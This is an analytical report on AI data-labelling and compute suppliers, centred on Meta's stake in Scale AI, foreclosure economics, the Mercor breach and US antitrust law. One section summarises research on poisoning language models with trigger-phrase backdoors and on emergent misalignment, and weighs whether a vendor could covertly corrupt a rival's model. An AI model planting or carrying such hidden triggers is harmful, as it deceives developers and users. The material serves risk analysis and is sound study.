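An owner might profit by cutting rivals off from compute, but probably not from data labelling. Economists use the term foreclosure for denying rivals an input or a customer, or supplying them on worse terms. The owner loses the sales it refuses, so foreclosure is profitable only if rivals lose a lot of business and enough of it moves to the owner. A developer can usually replace a labelling vendor in weeks or months, which limits the business it loses, but it may wait a year or more for new compute. Owning a supplier also has benefits that don't depend on harming anyone, and studies of mergers in other industries disagree about whether those benefits or the effects of foreclosure are usually larger.

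### What a merged firm gains

The best-known gain from owning both is avoiding a double mark-up. Suppose one vendor and one developer face no competitors. The data behind each unit of an AI service costs the vendor $20, the developer has no other costs, and at a price of P dollars users buy 100 − P units. The vendor earns most by charging the developer $60 a unit. The developer then adds its own mark-up and charges users $80. It sells 20 units, so the vendor makes $800 and the developer $400. If the two merge, the data costs the combined firm $20 a unit, and it earns most by charging users $60. It sells 40 units and makes $1,600. Combined profit rises by a third, and the price to users falls by a quarter.

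A real labelling merger would save less, because vendors compete and can't charge monopoly prices. The developer could get the same saving without a merger by paying the vendor a fixed fee and then buying each unit at cost. Firms in the model in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* (Hart and Tirole, 1990) can sign such contracts, so the double mark-up gives them no reason to merge. A minority stake removes only part of the mark-up. If Scale made $30 million of profit on Meta's orders, about $15 million would belong to Meta.

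An owner can also direct a supplier more closely than a customer can. Hart and Tirole point out that a customer unhappy with a vendor's manager can only end the relationship, while an owner can dismiss the manager. When a developer wants to change its grading rules halfway through a project, a vendor it owns has less reason to haggle. But the manager of an owned vendor also has less reason to look for cheaper or better methods, because the owner takes the gains.

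Ownership can also protect investment. If a vendor spends $10 million building a simulated hospital system that only one developer wants, that developer can then offer $6 million, knowing that nobody else will buy it. A vendor that expects this won't build the system, a problem economists call hold-up. Hart and Tirole conclude that a merger to solve hold-up increases competition and lowers prices. The argument is fairly weak for labelling, since most products suit several developers and a developer can agree to pay the vendor in advance. It is stronger for a data centre designed around one tenant, although developers have mostly dealt with this risk through long leases.

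### How a merged firm can hurt its rivals

Hart and Tirole described three situations in which a vertical merger harms competitors. They were responding to some economists and lawyers who had argued that such a merger could not add to a firm's market power. On that argument, if a supplier with 10% of its market merges with a buyer that has 10% of its own, other firms still hold 90% at both stages.

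| Situation | When it arises | Who loses first | Closest case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back output | One supplier is much cheaper or better than the others | Rival developers | Advanced chips |
| Scarce supplies | Suppliers cannot meet demand | Rival developers | Rented compute |
| Scarce needs | Suppliers have spare capacity | Rival suppliers | Vendors that lose a large buyer |

A dominant supplier would like to sell a small quantity to one buyer at a very high price, but the buyer refuses because it expects the supplier to then sell more to a competitor, which would push prices down. After the supplier merges with that buyer, sales to the competitor reduce the merged firm's own profit, so it has a reason to stop making them.

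The other two situations are simpler. When supplies are scarce, the merged firm sends what it has to its own developer. When buyers are scarce, the merged developer buys only from its own supplier, and the other suppliers lose a customer. Users are harmed mainly if a firm then leaves the market. A supplier that loses too much business may close, leaving the merged firm to sell to everyone on its own terms.

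Labelling doesn't currently look much like the scarce-needs case, because demand for human data is growing quickly and Mercor kept growing after it lost Meta's orders. Compute resembles the scarce-supplies case, because developers want more chips and electricity than suppliers can deliver.

Hart and Tirole also predict that rivals may respond by merging with suppliers of their own. Google instead responded to Meta's investment by turning to other vendors, which costs less than a merger when good independent vendors exist.

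An owner could raise its rivals' costs instead of refusing to supply them. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss in the hope of profiting after its competitors close. Higher costs make rivals cut output, so the firm can raise its price or win customers immediately, even if no rival ever closes.

Their condition for profit is that the market price must rise by more than the firm's own average cost. They consider one large firm with a market share σ and many small competitors. Holding the large firm's output fixed, their result implies:

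price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × ε_s)]

The symbol ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and ε_s measures how strongly the small rivals expand. If the large firm has half the market, with ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, the price rises by half as much as the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). Raising that cost by $10 would raise the price by $5, so the strategy is profitable if it adds less than $5 to the large firm's own cost per unit.

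The strategy would have little effect with labelling, because data is a small share of a rival's costs. Even if a higher labelling price added $1 to every $100 of those costs, the market price would rise by only 50 cents in this example, and the rival could avoid the extra cost by buying labelling elsewhere.

A firm can raise rivals' costs without owning a supplier. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, an article in a policy journal, the aluminium company Alcoa allegedly signed contracts in 1914 that required electric utilities to withhold power from other aluminium producers, without having to buy the power itself. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) describes another method, "overbuying", which means purchasing more of an input than the firm needs. A rich developer could do this by hiring most of the specialists in a narrow field.

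Cutting off rivals can be profitable in theory, but it is much less clear how often it happens in practice. Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, included the reactions of independent suppliers and found that foreclosure can still happen when every firm pursues its own interest. Coate and Kleit, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, tested the theory on two well-known cases and found that it fitted the facts of neither. They accepted that firms could raise rivals' costs in theory but thought the practical uses "extremely limited". O'Brien (2008), in *The Antitrust Treatment of Vertical Restraints Beyond the Possibility Theorems*, complained that the newer research mostly proves that harm is possible and rarely discusses when to expect it.

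Hart and Tirole recommend the most suspicion when the merging firms are large or unusually efficient, and when they have done a lot of business with outsiders. Scale had sold to nearly all the leading developers, so Meta's investment in it meets the second condition. Whether cutting off the outsiders would have been profitable depends on how much they stood to lose.

### An illustrative refusal

Suppose that a developer owns a labelling vendor, and a rival developer spends $200 million a year there. That is what Google had planned to spend with Scale in 2025, but the other figures are invented. The vendor makes a 50% margin, so refusing the rival costs it $100 million a year in profit. Without the data, the rival's products get worse and it loses sales. Suppose 20% of those lost sales move to the owner, which also makes a 50% margin on them. Each dollar that the rival loses then brings the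 owner 10 cents of profit, and the refusal pays only if the rival loses more than $1 billion a year:

$200 million × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) = $1 billion

Easy switching makes a loss that large unlikely. Suppose the rival sells $10 billion of AI services a year and replaces the vendor in three months. It sells $2.5 billion in that time, so losing one of its several vendors would have to reduce those sales by 40%. If losing the vendor delays a model, the damage could last longer, because some users who leave don't return. But most of the harm stops once the rival has a new vendor, while the owner keeps losing $100 million a year until the rival comes back as a customer. Other customers may also leave for fear of being cut off. If three more left, worth $300 million a year together, the owner would give up $250 million, and the refused rival would have to lose $2.5 billion in sales for the owner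 to break even.

The 20% is probably too high for a developer that is behind. Suppose the rival has 40% of the market, the owner has 5%, and users who leave the rival choose among the remaining developers according to market share. The owner, with 5 of the remaining 60 points, then gets about 8% of those users, and the rival must lose $2.4 billion. Meta was behind when it bought its stake, so it was poorly placed to win the customers of a weakened Google or OpenAI.

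A developer that owns only part of the vendor can profit more easily from cutting off a rival. With a 49% stake, it bears only $49 million of the lost profit but keeps everything it gains from the rival's customers, which lowers the threshold to $490 million. The vendor's other shareholders would lose $51 million and get nothing back, so they would have reason to object. Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes while Meta holds them, so it would also need someone at Scale to carry out the refusal.

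Cutting off a rival's compute, by contrast, could be slightly profitable. Suppose the rival spends the same $200 million renting a cluster of chips to train its next model, and can't replace the cluster for a year. It sells $3 billion of AI services a year, and going a year without a new model costs it 40% of those sales, or $1.2 billion. The owner wins $240 million of the lost sales and makes $120 million on them, which is more than the $100 million it gave up by refusing the rival.

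The owner would probably do better than that, because chips are scarce and another customer will want them. If it rents out the cluster again within three months, it loses only $25 million, and refusing the rival is profitable once the rival has lost $250 million. It could also use the chips for its own models. A shortage therefore prolongs the rival's losses and shortens the owner's. In labelling, the rival recovers quickly, and the owner has to compete with many other vendors for new customers.

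Very large tenants have some protection from their size. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for compute. If SpaceX made a 50% margin on that and couldn't rent the space out again, refusing Anthropic would cost it $7.5 billion a year. On the same assumptions as before, Anthropic would have to lose $75 billion in sales for SpaceX to profit. Reflection AI's contract, worth $1.8 billion a year, is easier to end and replace. But even if SpaceX found another tenant in three months, Reflection would have to lose $2.25 billion in sales, and a start-up is unlikely to have that much. SpaceX would be more likely to profit from refusing a developer with a lot of customers and a fairly small compute contract that it can't replace.

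These calculations cover one year at a time, so they leave out the benefit of permanently removing a competitor. A developer that spends a year without chips may lose researchers and investors and never catch up, and the owner would then profit for much longer. An owner might accept a short-term loss to achieve this, even if the rival were a start-up with few sales. This is a serious concern for compute but a weak one for labelling, because a rival that lost its labelling would be back at work long before it had to give up.

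### Worse service instead of refusal

A rival can easily notice when an owner refuses to serve it. The owner could instead keep taking the rival's money but give it slower or less reliable service, and would lose nothing unless the rival found out or left.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models this for companies that sell access to their AI models and also sell their own applications. The provider can give rival applications slower answers or fewer features than its own. It does so when:

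α × m × s_U × (1 − s_U + s) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the provider gains by winning users, which depends on how much an application's quality comes from the model (α), the provider's profit margin on its own application (m), its share of users (s_U) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access revenue it risks, which depends on the price of access (p), the chance that a rival buys it (ρ), how sharply that chance falls as service gets worse (η) and the quality the rival receives (q).

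With the invented values α = 0.6, m = 1, s_U = 0.4, s = 0.2, p = 0.1, ρ = 0.8, η = 1 and q = 0.5, the left side is 0.192 and the right side is 0.16, so the provider gives its rivals worse service. If rivals are twice as ready to leave, η is 2 and the right side rises to 0.32, so the provider has no reason to worsen their service. The result of the worked example also depended on how easily customers can go elsewhere.

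Besanson applied his model to four companies and judged that Google and OpenAI had the strongest incentives to discriminate. He saw the risk at Anthropic mainly in coding tools, where Claude Code competes with products built on Anthropic's models. He presents these as rough comparisons rather than measurements. His basic model has a single provider, while the market in April 2026 had three large ones. He also notes that software for switching between models weakens the incentive.

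He adds that a provider could reserve its most capable model for chosen partners. Competition among ordinary models would not erode this advantage, so it could last longer than one gained through slower service. A cloud company could similarly keep the newest chips for its own training and rent older ones to other developers. A labelling vendor could give rivals its less experienced experts, but those rivals could compare the results with other vendors' work and move their orders.

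### When does a loss of choice outweigh the savings?

The merger model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* can show when saving the licence fee outweighs losing the freedom to switch suppliers. Before the merger, a developer licenses its AI model to a separate company, the deployer, which turns it into an application.

The economic model covers two periods. In the first, only the established developer's AI model is available. The deployer pays a fee for each unit of use and spends money adapting the AI model, and better adaptation brings more use. The developer also decides how much technical information to publish. Publishing more makes its AI model cheaper to adapt but also helps a later competitor. In the second period, a newcomer offers another AI model at a low fee. The deployer can switch, but it loses the experience that made the first one cheaper to adapt. The parameter k measures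 the value of that experience. The merged firm publishes everything and must use its own AI model in both periods.

With the values used in the paper's figures, its formulas give the separate deployer's application a quality of about 3.1 in the first period and 14.1 in the second, after the deployer switches to the newcomer. If experience is worth nothing, the merged firm's application has a quality of 6.25 in both periods, so the merger makes users better off at first, because there is no internal fee, and much worse off later. When k is 0.1, the merged firm's quality reaches about 10.2 in the second period, and when k is 0.2, it matches the separate deployer's.

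The merged firm earns more than the two separate firms combined once k passes about 0.12, but users are better off overall only once k passes about 0.17. Between those values, the firms would choose to merge even though users would be worse off overall. This gap could disappear under other assumptions about fees.

In labelling, the vendor is the supplier and the developer is its customer. The fee corresponds to the vendor's margin, and experience corresponds to what the vendor and developer have learned about working together. That learning seems fairly weak, since developers often move their orders between vendors, and new vendors keep appearing. A developer loses most by buying only from its own vendor under these conditions.

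Meta didn't accept that restriction. It invested in Scale and kept buying from others, and an extension of the model supports that choice. A merged firm that can still use the newcomer for some of its work does so when the newcomer is better, and users benefit. But after strong experience, the firm may later use its own supplier for everything, without considering the harm to users or to the newcomer.

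The model is less useful for compute because it leaves out shortages, which matter most there. Experience does matter for compute, since engineers adapt their software to particular chips and would need time to switch to others.

It also contains only one deployer, so it can't show whether an owner would cut off competing developers. It does show whether the merged firm and its users gain, and what happens to a newcomer that loses a possible customer. Its result gives the buyer of a labelling company more reason for caution than it gives that buyer's rivals.

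### What happened after real mergers?

Studies of vertical mergers do not settle whether harm or benefit is more common. The best-known reviews, from 2005 and 2007, reported many benefits and little harm. *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* (Beck and Scott Morton, 2020) re-examined their 31 relevant studies and found much weaker support. Six relied on share prices, which can't show whether the merged firm has become more efficient or started cutting off rivals, because a rival's shares fall in either case. Eight compared different firms without following them over time, so other differences between the firms might explain the results. Four covered markets where state laws had banned integration to protect local retailers.

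They also counted 17 newer studies. Eleven found some evidence of harm, nine found some benefit, and so at least three found both.

Cable television companies that owned channels could save money but also keep competing channels off their systems. One study that Beck and Scott Morton review found both effects, with a small net gain for viewers that could have been due to chance. Another found that integration made programmes cheaper to supply but raised subscribers' bills, leaving society worse off by about 60 cents per subscriber a year. In ready-mixed concrete, integrated firms charged less and sold more, but this was due to the size of their concrete business, not their ownership of cement plants, so a firm could have got the same benefit by growing without a vertical merger.

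*Integrating the Literature* reviews much the same research and reaches the opposite conclusion. It ranks studies by the strength of their methods and finds that the strongest show only beneficial or neutral effects, mostly beneficial. Its explanation is that, under standard assumptions, removing the double mark-up tends to outweigh or limit the harm. The two reviews disagree about which studies to trust, but both face a problem that Beck and Scott Morton raise. Authorities may deter or block the worst mergers, so researchers mostly see the milder ones, and their results can't show what would happen if authorities allowed the worst.

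The industries studied are also poor guides to AI. Researchers study markets with good data, such as petrol, fast food and cable television, and many of these are competitive or heavily regulated. Fast food is a reasonable comparison for labelling, where many firms compete, but none of these markets has a supplier as dominant as Nvidia. The evidence is therefore more reassuring about a developer buying a data vendor than about one controlling scarce chips.

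A firm that owns a supplier doesn't always buy from it. In *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014) found that when American firms owned plants at successive stages of production, about half of the earlier-stage plants reported no shipments to the same firm's later plants. They suggest that firms own such chains mainly to share intangibles, such as management skill, rather than to move goods between plants.

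Ownership still affects trade. *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (Atalay, Hortacsu and colleagues, 2017) found that when a firm has one more plant in an area, its shipments there rise as much as if the distance had fallen by 40%. Both findings can be true, because a firm may favour its own plants when they need what it makes and still own many that don't.

Meta's investment in Scale fits this pattern reasonably well if Meta mainly wanted Wang and his knowledge of the data business. In that case Meta had little reason to refuse Google's business, and Google's departure was an unwanted side effect of the deal.

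## What can a labelling company's owner learn about, or change in, other developers' models?

A labelling company's owner could learn what its rivals want to improve, where their models fail and roughly when they plan to release them, but not enough to copy a model. It might also be able to corrupt the training data a rival buys. Experiments suggest that a small amount of bad data can be enough to affect a model, but no public report describes an owner doing this to a customer. The two best-known exposures of customers' material, at Scale AI in 2025 and Mercor in 2026, came from security failures, and no developer owns Mercor.

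### What a vendor sees

A labelling vendor needs to know a good deal about the customer's model to do its work. The people who write practice tasks need to know which skill the developer wants and how hard the tasks should be. The people who rank answers see what the model produces, sometimes before the developer has released it.

| What the vendor holds | What a competitor could infer | Why it may be worth less than it seems |
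|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Which skills or products come next | Most developers want similar skills |
| Grading rules | What the customer counts as a good answer | The released model's answers show much of this |
| Model outputs | How good an unreleased model is | The vendor sees only selected answers |
| Known weaknesses | Which tasks the model fails, and how fast it is improving | The weakness may be gone by release |
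| Timing and size of orders | When a training run or launch is near | Orders also change with budgets |

A vendor may learn the most from pass rates. Developers want tasks that their model solves only some of the time, so the vendor has to find out how often the model succeeds. Suppose a vendor writes 300 payment tasks like the one described earlier, and the customer's unreleased model solves 10% of them in March and 50% of a similar set in May. The vendor then knows how fast the model is improving at this kind of programming, perhaps months before the public does. It still can't tell whether the gain came from its own tasks, another vendor's tasks, a better algorithm or more compute.

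The grading rules are probably the most useful thing to copy. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes a practice environment that imitates PowerPoint. The vendor may hire consultants and designers to write the rules for a good presentation. First versions often contain bugs or reward the wrong thing, and the developer wastes training time discovering this. The article cites a study in which the model's attempts at tasks took up more than 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning. If a fifth of that time went on faulty tasks, a competitor that already knew which tasks to avoid would save about 14% of its reinforcement learning time.

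A vendor normally doesn't see a model's weights, because its workers get the model's answers through a website. It also doesn't see the training recipe, meaning the mix and order of the data, the algorithm's settings and the amount of compute. It knows only the data it makes or checks, a small part of what a frontier model trains on. A competitor that had all of a vendor's information about a customer would have a better idea of what to work on next, but would still have to do that work itself.

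### How the information could reach an owner

Owning shares in a vendor does not entitle a developer to the vendor's customer files. Customers usually protect those files with confidentiality agreements, and Meta's non-voting stake gives it no power to order anyone at Scale to break them.

Information could still reach Meta through people. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board when he joined Meta, and directors normally see large contracts and sales forecasts, so he could learn how much a rival was spending without seeing any project files. He also ran Scale until June 2025, when it worked for nearly all the leading developers, and about ten colleagues moved to Meta with him. Any duty of confidentiality would still apply to them, but nobody can check whether they use what they remember when choosing Meta's projects. By December 2026, what they had learned while working at Scale was 18 months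 old and probably of little use.

Employees can also carry secrets between independent vendors. Scale sued Mercor in September 2025 (Axios, *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor*, 2025). It alleged that a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling, had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor, his new employer.

Independent vendors can also sell what they learn. ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers. Some of these developers reportedly buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know the products work. An exclusive deal stops a vendor from reselling the same product, but its staff still remember which mistakes to avoid when they build a similar one for someone else. Surge AI advertises environments "built by the same experts behind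 our frontier-lab work".

According to Куликова's Russian news report *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, founders of micro1 and Scale publicly criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, denied helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue. ChinaTalk cites a Forbes figure of 2% for the second quarter of 2026.

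An owner that trains its own models has a different incentive from an independent vendor. Both would lose revenue if customers stopped trusting them, but the owner could also use a customer's information to compete with that customer.

### The files that Scale left open

In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale was managing work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters read thousands of pages across 85 documents, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. The documents contained internal instructions, training data and other project material.

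At least seven of the files were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Business Insider reported that these explained what Google thought was wrong with its chatbot, then called Bard, such as its trouble with complex questions, and how Scale's contractors should correct it. The xAI files included about 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation, and the Meta files linked to recordings of good and bad speech. A competitor could have learned each company's priorities and standards from this material, but not how to build its models. Some of it was also old, since Google had renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024.

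Business Insider found no sign that hackers had used the files, and there is no public evidence that Meta or any other competitor read them. Scale said it had switched off public sharing and was investigating.

### The Mercor breach

The attack on Mercor began on 27 March 2026, when a hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free third-party program that connects applications to AI services. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and they collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

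It is much less certain what the hackers took. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web reports that total as fact, while Nolan attributes it to the group. Drawing on court filings and the hackers' statements, The Next Web lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents.

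On those figures, nearly three-quarters of the data was about people who work for Mercor or had applied to. Customers' secrets could still have been exposed, because they take up very little space. A 100-page grading manual, for example, would fit in a few megabytes. Lapsus$ also published samples of what looked like Slack messages and internal tickets, where staff might well discuss customers' projects.

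Mercor's spokesperson would not say whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. In *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, Kannegieter also found it unclear how much training data or process knowledge had leaked. He noted that the hackers were reportedly asking $1 million for a copy of the data, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day to produce new data. If the copy included a large share of Mercor's projects, a buyer would have got years of expert work for less than Mercor was paying its contractors in a day.

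Mercor's customers reacted differently. Meta paused all its work with the company, and a spokesman confirmed an investigation, according to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running, and Anthropic declined to comment. 茄子 reported that Meta had still not resumed work in late July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers that month. Meta may have found it easier to stop because it had a stake in another vendor and had just moved thousands of engineers into data work.

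The contractors may have suffered more than the developers. Plaintiffs in a class action filed on 1 April claim that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. The stolen records may include their Social Security numbers.

### Could an owner corrupt a rival's model?

A vendor supplies material that a model learns from, so it could in principle change the model as well as observe it. Anyone who breaks into a vendor might be able to do the same. Social Media Today, a marketing news site, raised this worry about the Mercor breach, although there are no reports that the hackers altered anything. Some of Scale's open files also allowed editing, so a stranger could have rewritten the instructions for labelling workers.

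In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many corrupted training documents it takes to make models of several sizes produce nonsense whenever they meet a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, they made up about 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers found a similar pattern when they corrupted fine-tuning data, which is closer to what vendors sell.

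The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models probably have. Producing nonsense is a simple behaviour, and further training on clean data weakened the effect. The experiments therefore don't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model do something subtle, such as writing slightly unsafe software for one kind of customer.

An earlier paper, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), tested poisoned human preference rankings, the traditional product of labelling companies. It found that an attacker had to corrupt about 5% of the rankings for a hidden behaviour to survive the whole training process. A vendor that supplied a tenth of a developer's rankings would therefore have to falsify half of its work, and the customer would probably notice. But if a fixed number of examples is enough, as in the 2025 experiments,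 even a small supplier delivers enough data to include them.

Bad data can also have unintended effects. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples that contained security flaws. When the model was then asked a set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile. A saboteur would find such side effects hard to control, and they would help the customer notice that something was wrong. However, every example in that experiment was flawed, whereas a developer mixes a vendor's data with much other data.

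An owner would also have good reasons not to try to change a customer's model. The vendor's staff would have to cooperate or fail to notice. The owner couldn't see the customer's later training, so it wouldn't know until the release whether the change had survived. If the customer discovered the change, the vendor would probably lose all its other customers and face lawsuits. An owner that wanted a model with hidden loyalties could far more easily build them into its own.

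The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because sabotage can look like ordinary bad work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found that tests can reward wrong fixes by accident. A customer that found such a test in a delivery would have little reason to suspect it was deliberate.

### Promises and precautions

Soon after the deal, Scale promised customers that it would not give Meta access to its internal systems or their confidential information. The promise appeared on Scale's blog on 18 June 2025, in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), which also said that Wang would not take part in day-to-day operations. Two weeks later Droege, the interim chief executive, said that Meta had no "preferential access" to anything (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal*,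 2025). That is hard to reconcile with the "priority access" described in *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, unless the priority covers only the queue for scarce experts.

If Scale keeps these promises, Meta has no direct route to a rival's files. Customers have to trust Scale on this, since it has not published an independent audit. The promises also can't cover what Wang and his colleagues already knew. Within about a week of making them, Scale had to explain why strangers could open its customers' files. OpenAI denied that it was leaving because Meta might see its trade secrets, according to Jackson, but the sources who described Google's exit gave that reason.

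A customer can also protect itself by insisting on a separate team at the vendor that works in the customer's own software, so that the vendor keeps no copies. This costs more because the vendor can't move its best people between projects.

Splitting orders among several vendors limits what each one knows, but it also creates more places for a leak. If every vendor has a 5% chance of a serious leak in any year, a developer with one vendor has a 5% chance of exposing everything it has shared. With six vendors, it has about a 26% chance of at least one leak, but each leak would expose only about a sixth of the material. Splitting orders suits a developer whose secrets are valuable mainly in combination.

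Developers can check a vendor's data by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two. Chinese developers now do this and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Testing ten vendors this way uses a lot of compute because it takes eleven training runs, one with all the data and one leaving out each vendor in turn.

Reading a sample of the data costs less than comparing trained models, but it is easier to cheat. A later Huxiu article describes an order worth 5 million yuan, about $740,000, that passed through a chain of subcontractors. Workers labelled the first 5% carefully, and the other 95% was padding. Comparing trained models would probably reveal the padding, because worthless data doesn't improve the results. It would be less likely to reveal the kind of corruption Souly and colleagues tested, because a model that misbehaves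 only when its input contains a rare phrase scores normally otherwise.

### One supplier for many rivals

Moving to a supplier that no competitor owns removes the conflict of interest but not the risk of a leak. Mercor was working for Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when it was hacked, and The Next Web notes that one breach at such a supplier can expose all its customers at once. The problem extends beyond labelling. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reported that security incidents at the three developers involved the same outside testing company.

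Meta's investment may have increased this risk by pushing customers towards Scale's competitors. In 2025 Foody told Forbes that Mercor was seeing "a huge influx of demand" from companies leaving Scale. About nine months after the deal, hackers breached Mercor, and it lost control of its data. Some developers had probably moved work there from Scale by then, which put it out of Meta's reach but exposed it to the breach.

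Kannegieter wants the US government to help protect such vendors with threat intelligence, security testing and support after an attack, as the National Security Agency already does for some defence contractors. Such help could make another breach less likely, but it wouldn't stop a vendor's staff from using what they learned on one customer's project to help another. A developer that does all its labelling in-house avoids sharing a supplier, but it still has to keep the data secure. Meta failed to do that when it left recordings of its own employees open to people across the company.

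## What can competition authorities do about such a deal?

US authorities could still sue over Meta's investment in Scale AI, but they would probably lose, because Meta's rivals replaced Scale quickly. There is no public sign that a competition authority in any country has opened a case on the deal, but authorities often keep early inquiries confidential, so one may be under way. Authorities would have a stronger case against a developer that bought a supplier of scarce compute.

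### Why Meta needed no advance clearance

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large deals and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. The agencies use that time to decide whether to investigate further or ask a court to stop the deal. This requirement covers purchases of assets and of voting securities (shares that let their owner vote for directors).

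The minimum deal size for a filing was $126.4 million when Meta invested. It has since risen to $133.9 million, according to the law firm briefing *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (Torys, 2026). Meta paid more than a hundred times the minimum, but it did not have to file because its shares carry no votes. *Investigate Meta’s de facto vertical acquisition of Scale AI* (Public Knowledge, 2025), a letter to the FTC from twelve advocacy groups, describes the 49% stake as just below a 50% reporting threshold. That is misleading, because a 49% voting stake would have required a filing at this price.

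Hiring Wang and his colleagues did not trigger a filing either. Companies that make such deals argue that no voting securities or productive assets change hands, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's review *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

The agencies can disregard a structure whose purpose is to avoid filing. Godoy noted in *Meta's US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships* that they could investigate Meta on this ground. Meta could answer that it gave up votes to reassure Scale's other customers. Even if Meta lost that argument, the maximum fine for 18 months without a filing would be about $29 million at the 2025 rate of $53,088 a day, or 0.2% of what it paid for the deal.

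Meta's position is weaker if, as Newcomer's source said, it transferred its voting rights to Wang. Buying shares that never carried votes requires no filing, but buying ordinary shares and signing their votes over to someone else might have required one, because the rules depend on what the shares entitle their owner to do. The companies have not published the terms.

### Part-purchases and the du Pont case

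A deal that needs no filing can still be illegal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits buying "any part of the stock" of a company if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". It sets no minimum stake and covers non-voting shares. It exempts buyers who hold shares solely as an investment, but only if they do not use them "by voting or otherwise" to reduce competition. Meta would struggle to claim this exemption because it hired Scale's chief executive as part of the deal and reportedly agreed to years of data purchases.

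The leading precedent is *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1957. The chemical company du Pont had bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. By the 1940s it supplied about two-thirds of the paint and other finishes that GM bought. The Justice Department sued in 1949, and the Court ruled that du Pont had not won this business on merit alone. It held that section 7 of the Clayton Act covers stakes in customers and suppliers as well as competitors, and that the government can sue whenever a stake threatens competition, even 30 years after the purchase.

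Meta's stake is about twice as large as du Pont's, and the government still has plenty of time to sue. The other facts are less helpful to a case against Meta. Du Pont's shares, unlike Meta's, had votes, and the harm fell on other paint makers, which lost the chance to supply the largest car company. Meta is the customer in its deal, so the harm would instead fall on Scale's rivals Surge AI and Mercor, but Meta's core lab kept buying from both after Meta invested. The government would do better to argue that Meta could cut off or spy on Scale's other customers.

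The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, which Public Knowledge quotes, support that kind of argument. They warn that an investor without control may still influence a company's decisions, see competitors' sensitive information or lose some of its own incentive to compete. Courts often consult the guidelines but do not have to follow them.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) pointed out that the agencies could use it against deals like Meta's, though they have rarely done so. Wang is a Meta executive and chairs Scale's board, but the two companies are mainly customer and supplier. Both make AI tools, so they may compete a little, but the law exempts them if either one's competing sales are below 2% of its revenue. Meta's revenue was about $165 billion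 in 2024, so its 2% threshold is about $3.3 billion, more than three times Scale's total sales.

National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* summarises David Wong's argument in the Yale Law Journal that a start-up's leaders and core technical team can be "assets" under section 7. If a court agreed, the government could challenge a hiring deal that involved no shares. The argument would help much more against Microsoft, which hired most of Inflection's staff, than against Meta, which took only a few people from Scale.

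### What the government would have to prove

When a supplier and a customer merge, the government has to show that the merged firm would be able to hurt rivals, would profit from doing so, and would harm competition as a result. When two large competitors merge, the government can instead rely on their combined market share, and the companies then have to explain why the merger would do no harm.

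Challenging a vertical merger in court rarely succeeds in the US. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson counted five vertical mergers that the government has taken to court since 2017 and said it lost all but one (*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2026). Between 1980 and 2017 the agencies settled many vertical cases but took none to trial.

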